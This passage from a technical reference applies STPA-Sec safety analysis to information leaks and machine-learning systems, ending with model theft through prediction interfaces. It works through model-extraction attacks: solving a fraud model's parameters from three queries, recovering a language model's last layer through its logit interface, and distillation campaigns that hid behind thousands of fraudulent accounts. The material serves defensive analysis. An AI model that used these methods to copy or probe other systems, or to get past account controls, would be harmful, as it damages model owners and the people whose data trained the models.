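| IFB-16 | A control unit carries out a service with a risk of leakage | H-1 |
| LS-13 | The transmission has no adequate protection against leaks | IFB-11 |
| LS-14 | The link is open, so an adversary can get at the data on it | IFB-11 |
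| LS-21 | The service has no adequate protection against leaks | IFB-16 |

Of the 17 insecure behaviours and 23 scenarios in the whole analysis, two behaviours and three scenarios concern leaks. The others concern forged or altered data, blocked messages and delays, and an ordinary STPA-Sec analysis would also cover many of them.

The team also narrowed the method by assuming that the system works properly unless somebody interferes on purpose, and by excluding development errors and random hardware faults. Their analysis would therefore miss a programmer mistakenly switching off encryption, although this would expose the owner's data just as much as an attack. STPA-Sec normally covers both mistakes and attacks.

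### What the comparisons found

In the update study, Yu and colleagues compared their results with an attack tree from EVITA, a vehicle security project. An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and branches into ways of reaching it. All ten of EVITA's attack methods matched at least one of the 23 scenarios, while some scenarios, such as an attacker bypassing the data check, did not appear in the tree. This is some evidence that the data-flow version finds at least as much as a threat-based method. The comparison did not include the original STPA-Sec.

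That comparison used a Bluetooth key, which lets a driver lock and unlock a car by smartphone. An early account, *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020), makes the bolder claim that every STPA-Sec scenario had a counterpart in the data-flow analysis, which also contained others. However, the paper gives no totals, and its one example of a scenario that STPA-Sec cannot find is an attacker who occupies the computing resources so that a function runs late. This is a problem of availability rather than secrecy.

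In the version that Yu et al. published in 2021, the STPA-Sec analysis did find a leak, an insecure control action in which the phone registers with the server but reveals the account ID and password. The causes it lists are missing protection on the phone, eavesdropping in transit, and missing protection on the server. The analysis could find this leak because both analyses began with the same losses and vulnerabilities, including leaks of sensitive information. The prompt to consider confidentiality comes from the new method, so an ordinary STPA-Sec analysis might not start with that vulnerability.

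The same people also carried out both analyses, and in the early account they admit that this might affect the validity of the outcome. The 2021 article is more cautious and calls the new method a complement to STPA-Sec, perhaps partly because of peer review. According to PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer could not see why a lack of information-technology detail was a limitation of STPA-Sec, and suggested describing the new method as an augmentation that "reorients the scope". The published article uses that phrase and calls the car key a toy example.

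A study of an autonomous boat provides better evidence that STPA-Sec can miss leaks. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) describes an analysis of ReVolt, a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship, using STPA and STPA-Sec. The loss list included "loss of information", but the team found that STPA-Sec could still overlook weaknesses that leak information without endangering the boat. They then converted the control diagram, box for box, into a data-flow diagram and found five more threats, most of them due to missing encryption. Misuse diagrams gave two more threats than STPA-Sec alone, and an attack tree and a business-process diagram gave one more each.

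These numbers are small and come from one team re-examining a system it already knew, and a second look might find something with any diagram. Missing encryption can also let an attacker tamper with messages, so not all five threats are only about secrecy. Still, the boat's analysts had listed the information loss and apparently missed ways it could happen, so a complete loss list is not enough by itself.

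### Leveson's case for a single analysis

Leveson's position is nearly the opposite of Yu's. She treats hazard and vulnerability as basically equivalent and defines safety as freedom from losses of any kind, so for her security is already part of safety and needs only a few extra causal scenarios at the end of the analysis.

Her example is again the airliner's automatic brake. A failed wheel-speed sensor could keep the brake from acting after touchdown, and the analyst adds forged speed readings or a cut in the sensor's power as other possible causes. Leveson also thinks security people already spend too much effort on protecting information, and that the loss of a power grid or a space mission matters at least as much.

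She lists disclosure to an adversary among the possible attacks on feedback and other information, but none of her brake scenarios is a disclosure. Like model inversion in the d-Nav analysis, disclosure could enter this analysis only as a step towards physical harm.

Leveson could answer that the analysts of the brake did not care who knows the wheel speed. If they had, they would have listed its disclosure as a loss and derived a hazard from it. This is consistent with her definitions, but it means that if the loss list was written only for accidents, the additions for security begin in the first step.

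### Howard's attempt to reconcile the terms

Howard's doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety* (2019), takes a position between these two. Howard accepts Leveson's theory of control but says that attempts to analyse safety and security together have had trouble reconciling the two fields' approaches and terms. He argues that security is a "second-class" concern in the existing STPA family, because analysts consider it only as a cause of unsafe behaviour.

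Howard developed his own method, SE-STPA (Security-Enhanced STPA), in three versions, and the first two are useful evidence about Leveson's claim. The first changed STPA and STPA-Sec very little and was weak at identifying security problems that did not affect safety. The second put the security work into the search for causes, roughly where Leveson puts it. Howard tried this version on a smart electricity meter and reports limited success, since that one step had to cover the remaining safety problems as well as nearly all the security ones.

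The final version has a separate step in which the analyst describes who might attack the system and what they could do. Howard also calls every constraint a "critical requirement", whether it comes from studying control actions, adversaries or causes. Security and safety findings then go into one list and are checked with the same mathematical model of the system. He tried the method on a system of several drones.

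Howard developed and tested these versions himself, and he leaves a direct comparison with other combined methods to future work. It is also hard to tell how much the shared vocabulary contributed, because the separate step for adversaries was introduced at the same time. I expect the step to matter more, but its drawback is that analysts using SE-STPA have to consider possible attackers earlier, which STPA-Sec is designed to postpone.

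### A file copied while every command is correct

Suppose a manufacturer's server sends a car new software for its brakes. The package is genuine, and the car checks its signature, installs it on time and reports success. But a competitor's employee copied the package in transit and later studies the code, so the manufacturer loses a trade secret even though the brakes work correctly.

An analysis that lists only accidents as losses would record nothing here. STPA covers scenarios in which a controller issues an unsafe command and scenarios in which a safe command is not properly carried out, and neither happened. Listing an eavesdropper as another cause of brake failure would be pointless, because the brakes did not fail.

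The result changes if the manufacturer lists the loss of its trade secrets, with the hazard that outsiders can read an update package. This is a proper hazard for the same reason as the unprotected glucose readings in the d-Nav table. The command to send the package was correct for driving, but sending it over an open connection now leads to a hazard, so it is an unsafe control action of the ordinary "provided" type. Leveson is right that one concept covers both fields, but Howard is also right that someone has to translate, since a security engineer would probably have asked for "confidentiality" and a safety engineer for a system state.

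The competitor could instead copy the package from a supplier's backup server. In that case no command is being sent to the car, and a diagram of the update system may not include the backup. The table, an illustration written for this reference, covers both cases.

| Label | Entry | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 | Competitors obtain the manufacturer's secret code | |
| H-1 | Outsiders can read an update package | L-1 |
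| UCA-1 | The server sends the package over a connection that outsiders can read | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | The supplier does not withdraw an engineer's access to the backup server when the engineer leaves | H-1 |

An analyst could reach UCA-1 from an ordinary control diagram. UCA-2 fits STPA's "not provided" category equally well, but only an analyst who has drawn the backup server and the person who grants access to it will find UCA-2. Analysts using the data-flow version could miss it too, because the diagram in the update study stops at the vehicle's interface, and the ready-made list of functions in the car-key study includes transmitting, receiving and encrypting data but not storing them. Analysts might find UCA-2 through Howard's step for adversaries if they think of a dishonest insider, as he did for the smart meter.

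The gap therefore lies mainly in the control diagram, which shows who can instruct whom but not who else can read the information sent along an arrow or where copies of it remain. Analysts can already list the disclosure of secrets as a loss, as the teams that studied the taxis, the car key and the boat all did. They must then write a hazard for that loss, and the boat paper gives none for its information loss. They can also record a leak under the existing categories of unsafe action, as the STPA-Sec analysis of the car key did, although Yu's explicit question about leakage makes it harder to forget.

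In the boat study, the first data-flow diagram led to five more threats even though it had the same boxes as the control diagram. Its arrows showed data instead of instructions, which presumably made the analysts ask who could read that data. When the team later also drew data flows that don't control the boat, it added elements such as the 4G connection.

Yu et al. point out that their fuller diagram requires knowing how data move through the system, whereas a control structure needs less technical documentation and suits the concept stage. At that stage, a team designing an update service could write the loss, the hazard and a constraint that outsiders must not be able to read a package wherever it is. The team could add the links, the stores and the people with access as the design settles.

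## A generic supervised-learning system: losses listed before attacks

The car manufacturer could tell an analyst which code it wanted to keep secret, but an analyst who studies a whole class of systems has no owner to ask. *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System* (Parada, 2023), an MIT thesis, applies STPA-Sec to such a class and offers generalized recommendations. Parada chose supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples as the spam filter does, because machine learning as a whole was too broad.

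Parada argues for a systems method, which studies how a model interacts with everything around it, because the model may have millions or billions of parameters and people often cannot explain why it produced a particular output. This is a good reason to begin with losses, since a hospital can list the losses it wants to avoid without understanding its model's parameters. The argument helps less in the last step of STPA-Sec, where the analyst has to explain why the model might produce a harmful output.

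In an earlier paper, *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (2021), Shukla, Parada and Pearlson argued that AI systems raise their own security issues because they have components that traditional systems lack. These components allow new attacks, but they don't necessarily cause new kinds of damage.

### Many attacks, few consequences

Researchers at MITRE, the US non-profit organisation that maintains the CVE and CWE lists, observe in *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021) that software has many kinds of weakness, but the consequences of exploiting them fall into a few categories. They find that attacks on machine learning lead to the same categories, and they describe the consequences before the attacks. This is close to the order of STPA-Sec, although they use "vulnerability" in its everyday security sense.

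Two of the paper's examples show how different attacks can have the same result, a model misclassifying its input. Cylance sold a malware detector that used machine learning, and security researchers got malicious programs past it by adding strings of text that did not change what the programs did. Tumblr, a blogging site, began using a model to flag adult posts after a policy change in December 2018, and some users evaded it by mixing innocent material into their posts.

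Winder and colleagues take three categories from a report by NIST, the US standards institute. An attack violates integrity if it undermines the model's predictions, and availability if the model becomes unacceptably slow or stops working. It violates confidentiality if the attacker obtains usable information about the model, and a breach of privacy is the special case in which that information is personal data from the training set. Under each category they place consequences from the CWE list, and then they match these to attacks:

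- Data poisoning affects integrity.
- Evasion uses misleading inputs after training is complete, and also affects integrity.
- A sponge attack sends inputs that take the model an unusually long time or a lot of energy to process, which affects availability.
- An oracle attack queries the model to learn about it or its data, which affects confidentiality. Winder and colleagues also call this inversion, but their description is broad enough to include model extraction and membership inference.

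Other guides start with attacks instead of losses. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, groups threats by where the attack takes place because each place needs different defences. Model theft therefore appears three times: stealing the parameters from a live system, stealing them from the developers' environment, and reconstructing the model by using it. An STPA-Sec analysis can combine both approaches by listing model theft as one loss and the three routes as separate scenarios.

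Lists of attacks and weaknesses can become very long. SoS-VO's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems* summarises a study that examined a typical system component by component, from raw data to the learning algorithm. Not every item applies to every system. The think tank interface gives the example of a model that learns only after deployment, so an attacker has no earlier training data to poison. Long lists are useful when writing scenarios because the main danger there is forgetting a route.

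### Where the consequences belong

The table below applies the loss, hazard or scenario test to each consequence in *Odyssey*. Its first three columns follow Winder and colleagues, and the last is original to this reference.

| Category | Consequence | Attack | Place in STPA-Sec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Someone modifies the training data | Poisoning | Hazard if the system includes training, otherwise a cause in a scenario |
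| Integrity | An adversary's activity goes unrecognised | Evasion | Hazard |
| Integrity | The software runs unreliably | Poisoning | Hazard |
| Integrity | An outsider bypasses protection, gains privileges or runs commands | Evasion | Hazard |
| Availability | The model uses too much time or computing power | Sponge | Hazard |
| Confidentiality | An outsider reads data | Oracle | Loss if a stakeholder objects to the disclosure itself |

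All the attacks belong in the scenarios, and most of the consequences are hazards. If a malware detector lets a malicious program through, the computer's owner suffers a loss only when the program destroys files or steals money, and another safeguard may stop it first. A slow model is also a hazard, but where the system's whole purpose is to give prompt answers, as at the power plant, this hazard is very close to loss of mission.

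The place of confidentiality in the analysis depends on who is involved. A university that has published its model's parameters loses nothing when a stranger reads them, but a company that sells access to its model may lose its business. A person whose record the stranger uncovers would probably object even if nothing else happened. When disclosure is a loss, the hazard is again that outsiders can read the data.

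*Odyssey* therefore starts roughly one level below an STPA-Sec analysis. Winder and colleagues say that they present the categories without interpreting them for any particular mission, so that a designer can pick out the relevant ones, and that they leave risk aside because it depends so much on context. This is reasonable in a general guide, but an STPA-Sec analyst has to consider the mission from the start because the losses come from it.

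### One entry in two applications

A wrong prediction is at best a hazard, although it is the obvious first entry in a loss list for supervised learning in general, since prediction is all that supervised models have in common. It fails the test for a loss because few people would mind a wrong prediction that nobody saw or acted on, and because the designers have some control over how often the model is wrong. The losses it leads to depend entirely on the application.

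The table below, an illustration written for this reference, applies the entry to a film recommender and a tumour classifier.

| | Film recommender | Tumour classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts | Whether a viewer will enjoy a film | Whether a tumour is malignant |
| Wrong prediction | The viewer sees a dull suggestion | A malignant tumour gets the label "benign", or the reverse |
| Usual result | The viewer picks something else | A doctor notices the error, or acts on it |
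| A more precise hazard | A child's account offers a violent film | A patient with cancer goes home without treatment |
| Losses | Distress to the child, loss of customer satisfaction | Death or injury |

Loss of customer satisfaction is a legitimate loss. Thomas lists it as L-4 in a teaching example about a car, where loss of life is L-1. For a film recommender, it might well be L-1. Someone reading only the generic entry could not tell whether the system needs a doctor to review every output or only a button for hiding a film.

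The generic entry does not work well as a hazard either. Turned into a constraint, it becomes "the model must not give wrong predictions", which practically every supervised model would violate in use. A hazard should be a state that the system can be expected to avoid, so wrong predictions in general do not qualify, just as being in flight is not a hazard for an aircraft. The analyst has to say which error matters, for whom, and what would otherwise have caught it, and a generic analysis has none of this information.

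The direction of the error also matters. Trend Micro's *New Research Reveals How Adversarial Attacks Can Subvert Machine Learning Systems* describes a demonstration, from a paper in *Science*, in which altering a few pixels made a diagnostic system label a harmless skin lesion malignant. That error would likely cause worry and perhaps unnecessary surgery, while the opposite error could leave a cancer untreated. *Odyssey* would classify both as integrity violations by evasion, but a clinic would want very different safeguards against them.

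The loss categories cannot be ranked without knowing the application. Viewers might object much more to strangers learning what they watch than to any number of bad suggestions, so confidentiality could easily come first for the recommender. For the tumour classifier, most people would put wrong predictions first. The missing ranking is a serious gap because STPA-Sec can rank dangers only by the losses they lead to.

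The same problem arises with a somewhat narrower generic system. A session at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) applied STPA-Sec to a "representative" AI system that supports people's decisions. The session's examples of unsafe control actions include feedback delays when time is short. An hour's delay could kill someone if the system helps dispatch ambulances, but would hardly matter if it helps approve expense claims.

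Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, avoid most of this difficulty by analyzing the product. They want developers to carry out a hazard analysis for any software product that contains machine learning, and say few currently do. A product, even a simple film recommender, has users and an owner who can say what they value.

### Two named systems and their losses

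*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) shows how the loss list changes when the application is known. The paper applies ordinary STPA to two systems and concentrates on social and ethical harm, but some of its hazards involve attackers.

The first system is a risk score for prescription drugs. US states run monitoring programmes to curb addiction and overdoses, and most of these programmes require doctors and pharmacists to check a patient's score for possible drug misuse. The second is face recognition that helps police identify suspects from photographs. For the risk score, the team reduced a list of more than 30 losses to five. For face recognition, they divided the losses into those individuals suffer and those that only make sense for society as a whole.

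| System | Losses |
|---|---|
| Prescription risk score | Death, injury or disability; disparity of benefit or harm; social or economic injury; damage to the quality of healthcare; coerced criminality or unsafe treatment |
| Face recognition, society | Loss of justice; of public service resources; of opportunity for a population or group; of privacy |
| Face recognition, individuals | Loss of life, physical harm or harassment; loss of opportunity; of time, money or effort; of confidence in the justice system; of privacy or autonomy |

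"Coerced criminality" is the loss that occurs when patients who cannot get pain relief from a doctor turn to illegal drugs, with no protection against overdose. Identifying this loss requires knowing how doctors and pharmacists react to a high score and how patients in pain react to them, not just that the system uses supervised learning.

The team also found that the score might cause losses even when it predicts correctly. The programmes aim to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the score predicts drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs. Even a perfect predictor of diversion could lead doctors to withhold treatment from people who need it. An analyst who had listed only "wrong prediction" as a loss would miss this. Jatho and colleagues point out that opioid prescribing fell as the programmes spread while the overall overdose death rate rose. This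 is consistent with their concern but does not show that the scores caused any deaths. They say they found the mismatch immediately using STPA, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial work to find it, but the earlier work was already published, so the team may have known where to look.

Their hazard lists separate two kinds of wrong prediction, false positives and false negatives. For the risk score, they link excessive false positives to four of the five losses and excessive false negatives to two. For face recognition, they link a false match to seven of the nine losses and a false non-match to four. These counts give a designer a reason to treat the two errors differently, but they don't measure severity, and a false negative could still be the error that kills someone.

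An analyst who knows the application can also judge how many errors are too many. Jatho and colleagues calculate that a face recognition system with 99.9% accuracy, used on each of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults, would misidentify about 5,400 people. For the risk score, they cite research on models built from similar data, in which only 11% of the patients with the highest 1% of scores were true positives. Those top-scoring patients included 37% of all the patients the models should have identified. Similar figures would probably be acceptable for a film service.

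The lists sometimes put attacks among the hazards. The face recognition hazards include evading face detection, tampering with the photo database, and framing someone with an evasion attack. These belong in scenarios, and the framed person is an example of the hazard "false match". "Operator error" is also a cause. For the risk score, abandonment of the patient appears both as a hazard and as part of a loss. Naming an application evidently doesn't ensure that analysts classify each item correctly. The confusion does less damage here than in a generic list, because every hazard still refers to losses that somebody would recognise.

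Neither list includes theft of the model. Many of the states and pharmacies that use risk scores buy the same tool from one company, which would presumably object to a competitor copying it. The team was looking for harm to patients and the public, and worked from manuals, patents and legal documents without access to the real systems or their data. *Odyssey* would have helped here, because anyone working through its confidentiality category has to ask who might want to read the model. The generic list therefore works better as a check on a specific loss list than as a substitute for one.

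Jatho and colleagues warn that an STPA analysis depends on its experts much more than a conventional safety analysis does. They say a sociologist on the risk-score team benefited both studies, although the face recognition team consisted of four machine-learning researchers and an STPA expert. In interviews for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), practitioners liked starting from stakeholders, values and losses, but social scientists and ethicists said this step needs a thorough analysis of values and guidance on what is right.

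### The parts that carry over

The same practitioners found it hard to draw a control structure for a machine-learning model. A generic analysis may be more useful here, because development follows similar stages in many applications. Jatho and colleagues treat the development team as a controller and its decisions as control actions. The team controls three processes: framing the problem and choosing data, designing the model, and deploying and monitoring it.

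Some of the resulting unsafe control actions would apply to nearly any supervised system. Developers may fail to set criteria for which data to accept, give untrusted sources as much weight as trusted ones, or leave out defences against evasion. Without updates to the photo database, the stored faces grow old and stop matching, but updating too often is also unsafe because each update gives an attacker a chance to insert a false photo. The same problem arises in a film recommender that learns from new ratings, where an attacker could insert fake ones.

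Even so, the hazards that make these actions unsafe have to come from the application. Jatho and colleagues found 32 unsafe control actions for face recognition, each linked to entries in their list of 21 hazards. A tumour clinic could reuse many of the actions but would have to replace the hazards and losses, and decide again how often to update.

Technical defences need the same kind of decision. *Finding and Fixing Fragility in Machine Learning* (Jatho, 2023) combines the STPA work with a new defence against evasion that lets an image classifier answer "none of the above". On two standard collections of small photographs, the success rate of a set of benchmark attacks was lower than the model's error rate without any attack. Mislabelling these photographs harms nobody, so this result cannot show whether the defence is good enough for a particular use. In police work, "none of the above"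 might turn some false matches into non-matches, which Jatho and colleagues link to fewer losses. In a clinic, it would be safe only if a doctor then looked at the image.

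## A model sold through an interface: defining model theft

Suppose a company like the one that sells the prescription risk score keeps its model on its own server. Customers send the details of a case through an interface, pay a fee and get a prediction, but never see the model's parameters. The company earns money only by answering strangers' queries, but they can learn something about the model from every answer.

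### Three queries for a model with two features

Model extraction is easiest to follow with logistic regression, a simple and widely used kind of model. Say the company sells fraud scores to online shops, and its model considers two features of a card payment: the amount in thousands of dollars (x₁), and whether the card is foreign (x₂, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no). The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into the probability p that the payment is fraudulent:

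ln(p/(1−p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The right-hand side can be written as w·x + b for any number of features. An attacker who sends a query knows x₁ and x₂, and can calculate the left-hand side from the answer. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation with the same three unknowns, w₁, w₂ and b, so three suitable queries are enough to find them. The numbers below are invented.

| Query | x₁ | x₂ | Answer p | ln(p/(1−p)) | Equation |
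|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000, domestic card | 1 | 0 | 0.0759 | −2.50 | w₁ + b = −2.50 |
| $3,000, domestic card | 3 | 0 | 0.1824 | −1.50 | 3w₁ + b = −1.50 |
| $1,000, foreign card | 1 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.50 | w₁ + w₂ + b = −0.50 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 0.5, and subtracting it from the third gives w₂ = 2. The first equation then gives b = −3. The attacker can now score any payment for free. For $5,000 on a foreign card, the total is 1.5 and p is 0.82, the same answer the company would have sold. The queries have to vary in card type as well as amount, because payments with domestic cards alone would reveal nothing about w₂.

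*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) showed that d+1 such queries recover a logistic regression with d features. In the paper's tests, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries does not depend on how much training data the owner collected, so copying a model can cost far less than training it.

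The researchers also attacked two commercial services. Extracting a digit-recognition model from Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and extracting a credit-risk model from BigML took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. They had trained these models in their own accounts, so nobody lost a real product, but the services answered their queries as they would have answered any customer's.

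The obvious defence is to reveal less in each answer. If the fraud company rounded its answers to whole percentages, the attacker would see 8%, 18% and 38%, and the copy would score the $5,000 payment at 80% instead of 82%. Tramèr and colleagues likewise found that rounding to two or three decimal places weakened their attack on a related kind of model but didn't stop it. When they had only the predicted label, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", they needed 827 queries on average to match simple two-class models on over 99% of inputs. Copying small neural networks under the same restriction took about 108,000 queries, and the researchers doubted that this would cost less than paying for predictions honestly.

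### One layer of a large language model

A large language model has too many parameters to recover by solving a few equations, but an attacker may still be able to recover part of it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The last layer produces these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, which in babbage has 2,048 entries. The scores for different prompts can therefore vary in only 2,048 independent ways. Once attackers have slightly more than 2,048 full sets of scores, they can use linear algebra to recover the length of the list and the last layer's parameters, up to a change of coordinates that they cannot determine.

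OpenAI's interface showed only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers could therefore push a few tokens at a time into the top five and work out their original scores.

The researchers had OpenAI's permission, and the company confirmed the sizes they found. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the length of the internal list, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost about $2,000 or $8,000, depending on the version. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

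Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing that layer. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) mentions other parts that have been stolen, such as prompts and the decoding algorithm (the rule for choosing each token), but these are also isolated components. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether such attacks are a greater threat than distillation, which does not try to recover the model's parameters.

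### Training on another company's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

The first widely publicised case concerned R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Mahmood called the case a distillation attack and pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data. That alone does not show whose model was the teacher. In February 2026, OpenAI told the same committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models for distillation, and that accounts linked to them had disguised where their requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters,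 according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it grade answers so that its judgments could train another model.

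OpenAI later described a July 2026 campaign whose core participants were linked to Moonshot. More than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning, the working notes it produces before answering. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI said the attempts were not necessarily successful. In the same month, Moonshot denied that it had used distillation to create its Kimi K3 model.

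These reports come from companies with a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind them. They are fairly good evidence that somebody collected answers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much the resulting models gained, because a count of exchanges does not measure that gain.

OpenAI has published one experiment on that question. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company trained two copies of a student model on a teacher's programming and defensive security work, one with summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other with the full reasoning. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, the copy trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% with the largest allowance for thinking, and the copy trained on summaries scored 26.2%. With a small allowance, the full-reasoning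 copy did worse, scoring 13.6% against 18.0%. The comparison measures what the hidden reasoning adds, not what both students learned from the ordinary answers. But it suggests that records of harmless, permitted work can improve a student's offensive skills.

### Three things called theft

Discussions of stolen models often mix up three outcomes that call for different defences. The table separates them.

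| | Copying the weights | Recovering parameters | Imitating behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other party obtains | The file containing the parameters | Parameters calculated from answers | A different model, trained on answers |
| What it takes | Access to the server, a dishonest employee, or a captured device that carries the model | Queries and some knowledge of the model's mathematical form | Many queries, plus the means to train a model |
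| Resemblance to the original | Identical | Near-perfect for simple models, one layer for the large models above | Similar on the tasks covered by the answers |
| Main defence | Access control | Less informative answers | Limits on who collects answers, and how many |

Only the first outcome necessarily involves a break-in. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) classifies each attack it lists by whether it violates access rules in the technical sense. It classifies model stealing through queries as not violating them, because the attacker needs no special privileges and sends queries as any legitimate user would. The attacker may still violate a contract. OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, forbid using its models' outputs to build a substitute for them.

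The definition of model theft requires a working copy, so whether imitation counts is a matter of degree. A student model that matches its teacher only on programming tasks is a working copy for a customer who only wants programs. If an analyst lists "model theft" as a loss without saying whether it includes imitation, engineers may protect the model file but not the model's answers.

### Loss or hazard, depending on who objects

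For the fraud company's owners, theft is probably a loss in itself, because they regard the model as their property, much as the car manufacturer regarded its code as a trade secret. They might say they mind mainly because a competitor could undercut them, but they would still find the theft unacceptable even if the competitor hadn't sold anything yet.

The shops that buy the scores care about fraudulent payments, not about who owns a copy of the model, so for them theft is a step towards the loss. If a shop blocks every payment with a score of 50% or more, a criminal with the exact copy knows that a foreign-card payment below $2,000 will go through. The copy made from rounded answers puts the limit at about $2,060, which is nearly as useful.

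Model theft can also be a step toward exposing the people whose data trained the model. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face-recognition model, ran model inversion on their copy, and reconstructed the faces of all 40 people in the training data. This took about 41,000 queries, whereas attacking the original directly would have taken about 800,000. A stolen copy may also make it easier to work out whose records the training data included.

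Governments worry about what a copy could be used for. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a memo by White House official Michael Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign actors strip out security protocols and sell products that seem comparable at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* similarly argues that a student model can learn dangerous skills without inheriting the safeguards that made the teacher model refuse harmful requests. If someone uses the student model in a cyberattack, the loss is the damage to the victims, which they would suffer whether or not OpenAI had lost any property.

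The table below is this reference's own list of losses for a company that sells predictions from a hosted model. None of the published accounts contains such a list.

| Label | Loss | Who objects |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 | People are injured, or suffer serious damage to their property | The public |
| L-2 | Customers lose money to fraud | Shops and cardholders |
| L-3 | Private information about customers or people in the training data reaches people who are not entitled to it | Those people |
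| L-4 | The company no longer has sole use of its model | Its owners |
| L-5 | Customers cannot get predictions they have paid for | Customers |

Only L-4 is theft itself. L-1 is unlikely for a fraud score but might rank first for a general language model. The list should also record what it excludes, such as a competitor building an equally good model from its own data. The owners would dislike that too, but no interface design could prevent it.

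### A vulnerability made of correct answers

Theft is also a poor hazard, because the company cannot limit the use of a copy on somebody else's computer or take it back, just as the nuclear plant's engineers cannot steer a radioactive cloud. The last state the company can control is having released too much.

| Label | Entry | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| H-1 | The information released to one party is enough to rebuild the model, or a useful part of it | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4 |
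| H-2 | Outsiders can read the model's file | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4 |
| H-3 | The service refuses honest customers' requests | L-5 |
| H-4 | Unauthorised people can read customers' stored queries | L-3 |
| UCA-1 | The server answers a query when the sender's earlier answers, together with this one, are enough to rebuild the model | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | The operator does not close a group of accounts that are jointly collecting answers to train a copy | H-1 |
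| UCA-3 | The operator closes an account whose many similar queries come from ordinary business | H-3 |
| UCA-4 | The designers offer an option that reveals more about the model than customers need, when attackers can use it to calculate parameters | H-1 |

These entries, also written for this reference, apply whether stakeholders regard theft as a loss or only as a step towards one, but how much information is "enough" depends on the loss. The owners may mind only a copy good enough to sell, while a rough copy is enough for evasion. Tramèr and colleagues describe work from the same period in which copies that agreed with the original on only about 80% of inputs could still be used to design inputs that fooled it. The limit therefore has to suit the loss that needs the least information.

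UCA-1 is easy to miss because the third answer to the attacker is as accurate and prompt as the first two, and the payment being scored is ordinary. That answer completes the copy only because of what the attacker already knows.

STPA's fourth category, a control action continued for too long, helps in analyzing model theft. An insulin pump can deliver a fatal dose although no single drop is dangerous. An analyst would treat that infusion as one action that went on too long, and can treat all the model's answers to one customer the same way. But a pump has one patient and can count its drops, whereas the server may be unable to link a thousand accounts to one customer.

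H-1 also arises in ordinary use of the two-feature model. A shop that scores three suitably different payments has enough information to rebuild the model, even if it never tries. This is the same problem as the aircraft in flight, because the company cannot sell exact probabilities from this model and also avoid H-1. It could return only labels, use a more complex model, or accept that shops can make copies and earn money some other way, such as by updating the model often. If d-Nav's dosing model were as simple as this one, a patient's normal requests would exceed any safe limit.

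Nobody can identify the query that completes a copy of a large language model, because a student model improves gradually as it is trained on more answers. The company therefore has to define H-1 by a threshold, and it needs evidence to choose that threshold well.

### The feedback an operator would need

To avoid UCA-1 and UCA-2, the operator has to know which accounts belong to the same party. Anthropic says it linked accounts through internet addresses, request data, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Attackers can obscure these links. Moonshot used varied types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise, and one reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its data collection with unrelated customers' requests.

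The operator also needs a running record of what each party has received. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless. Anthropic recognised the campaigns from tens of thousands of variations across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. But Carlini and colleagues warn that stopping one attacker with many accounts would require pooling all users' queries, which is a serious privacy risk. The defence against H-1 in the table therefore makes H-4 more likely to matter.

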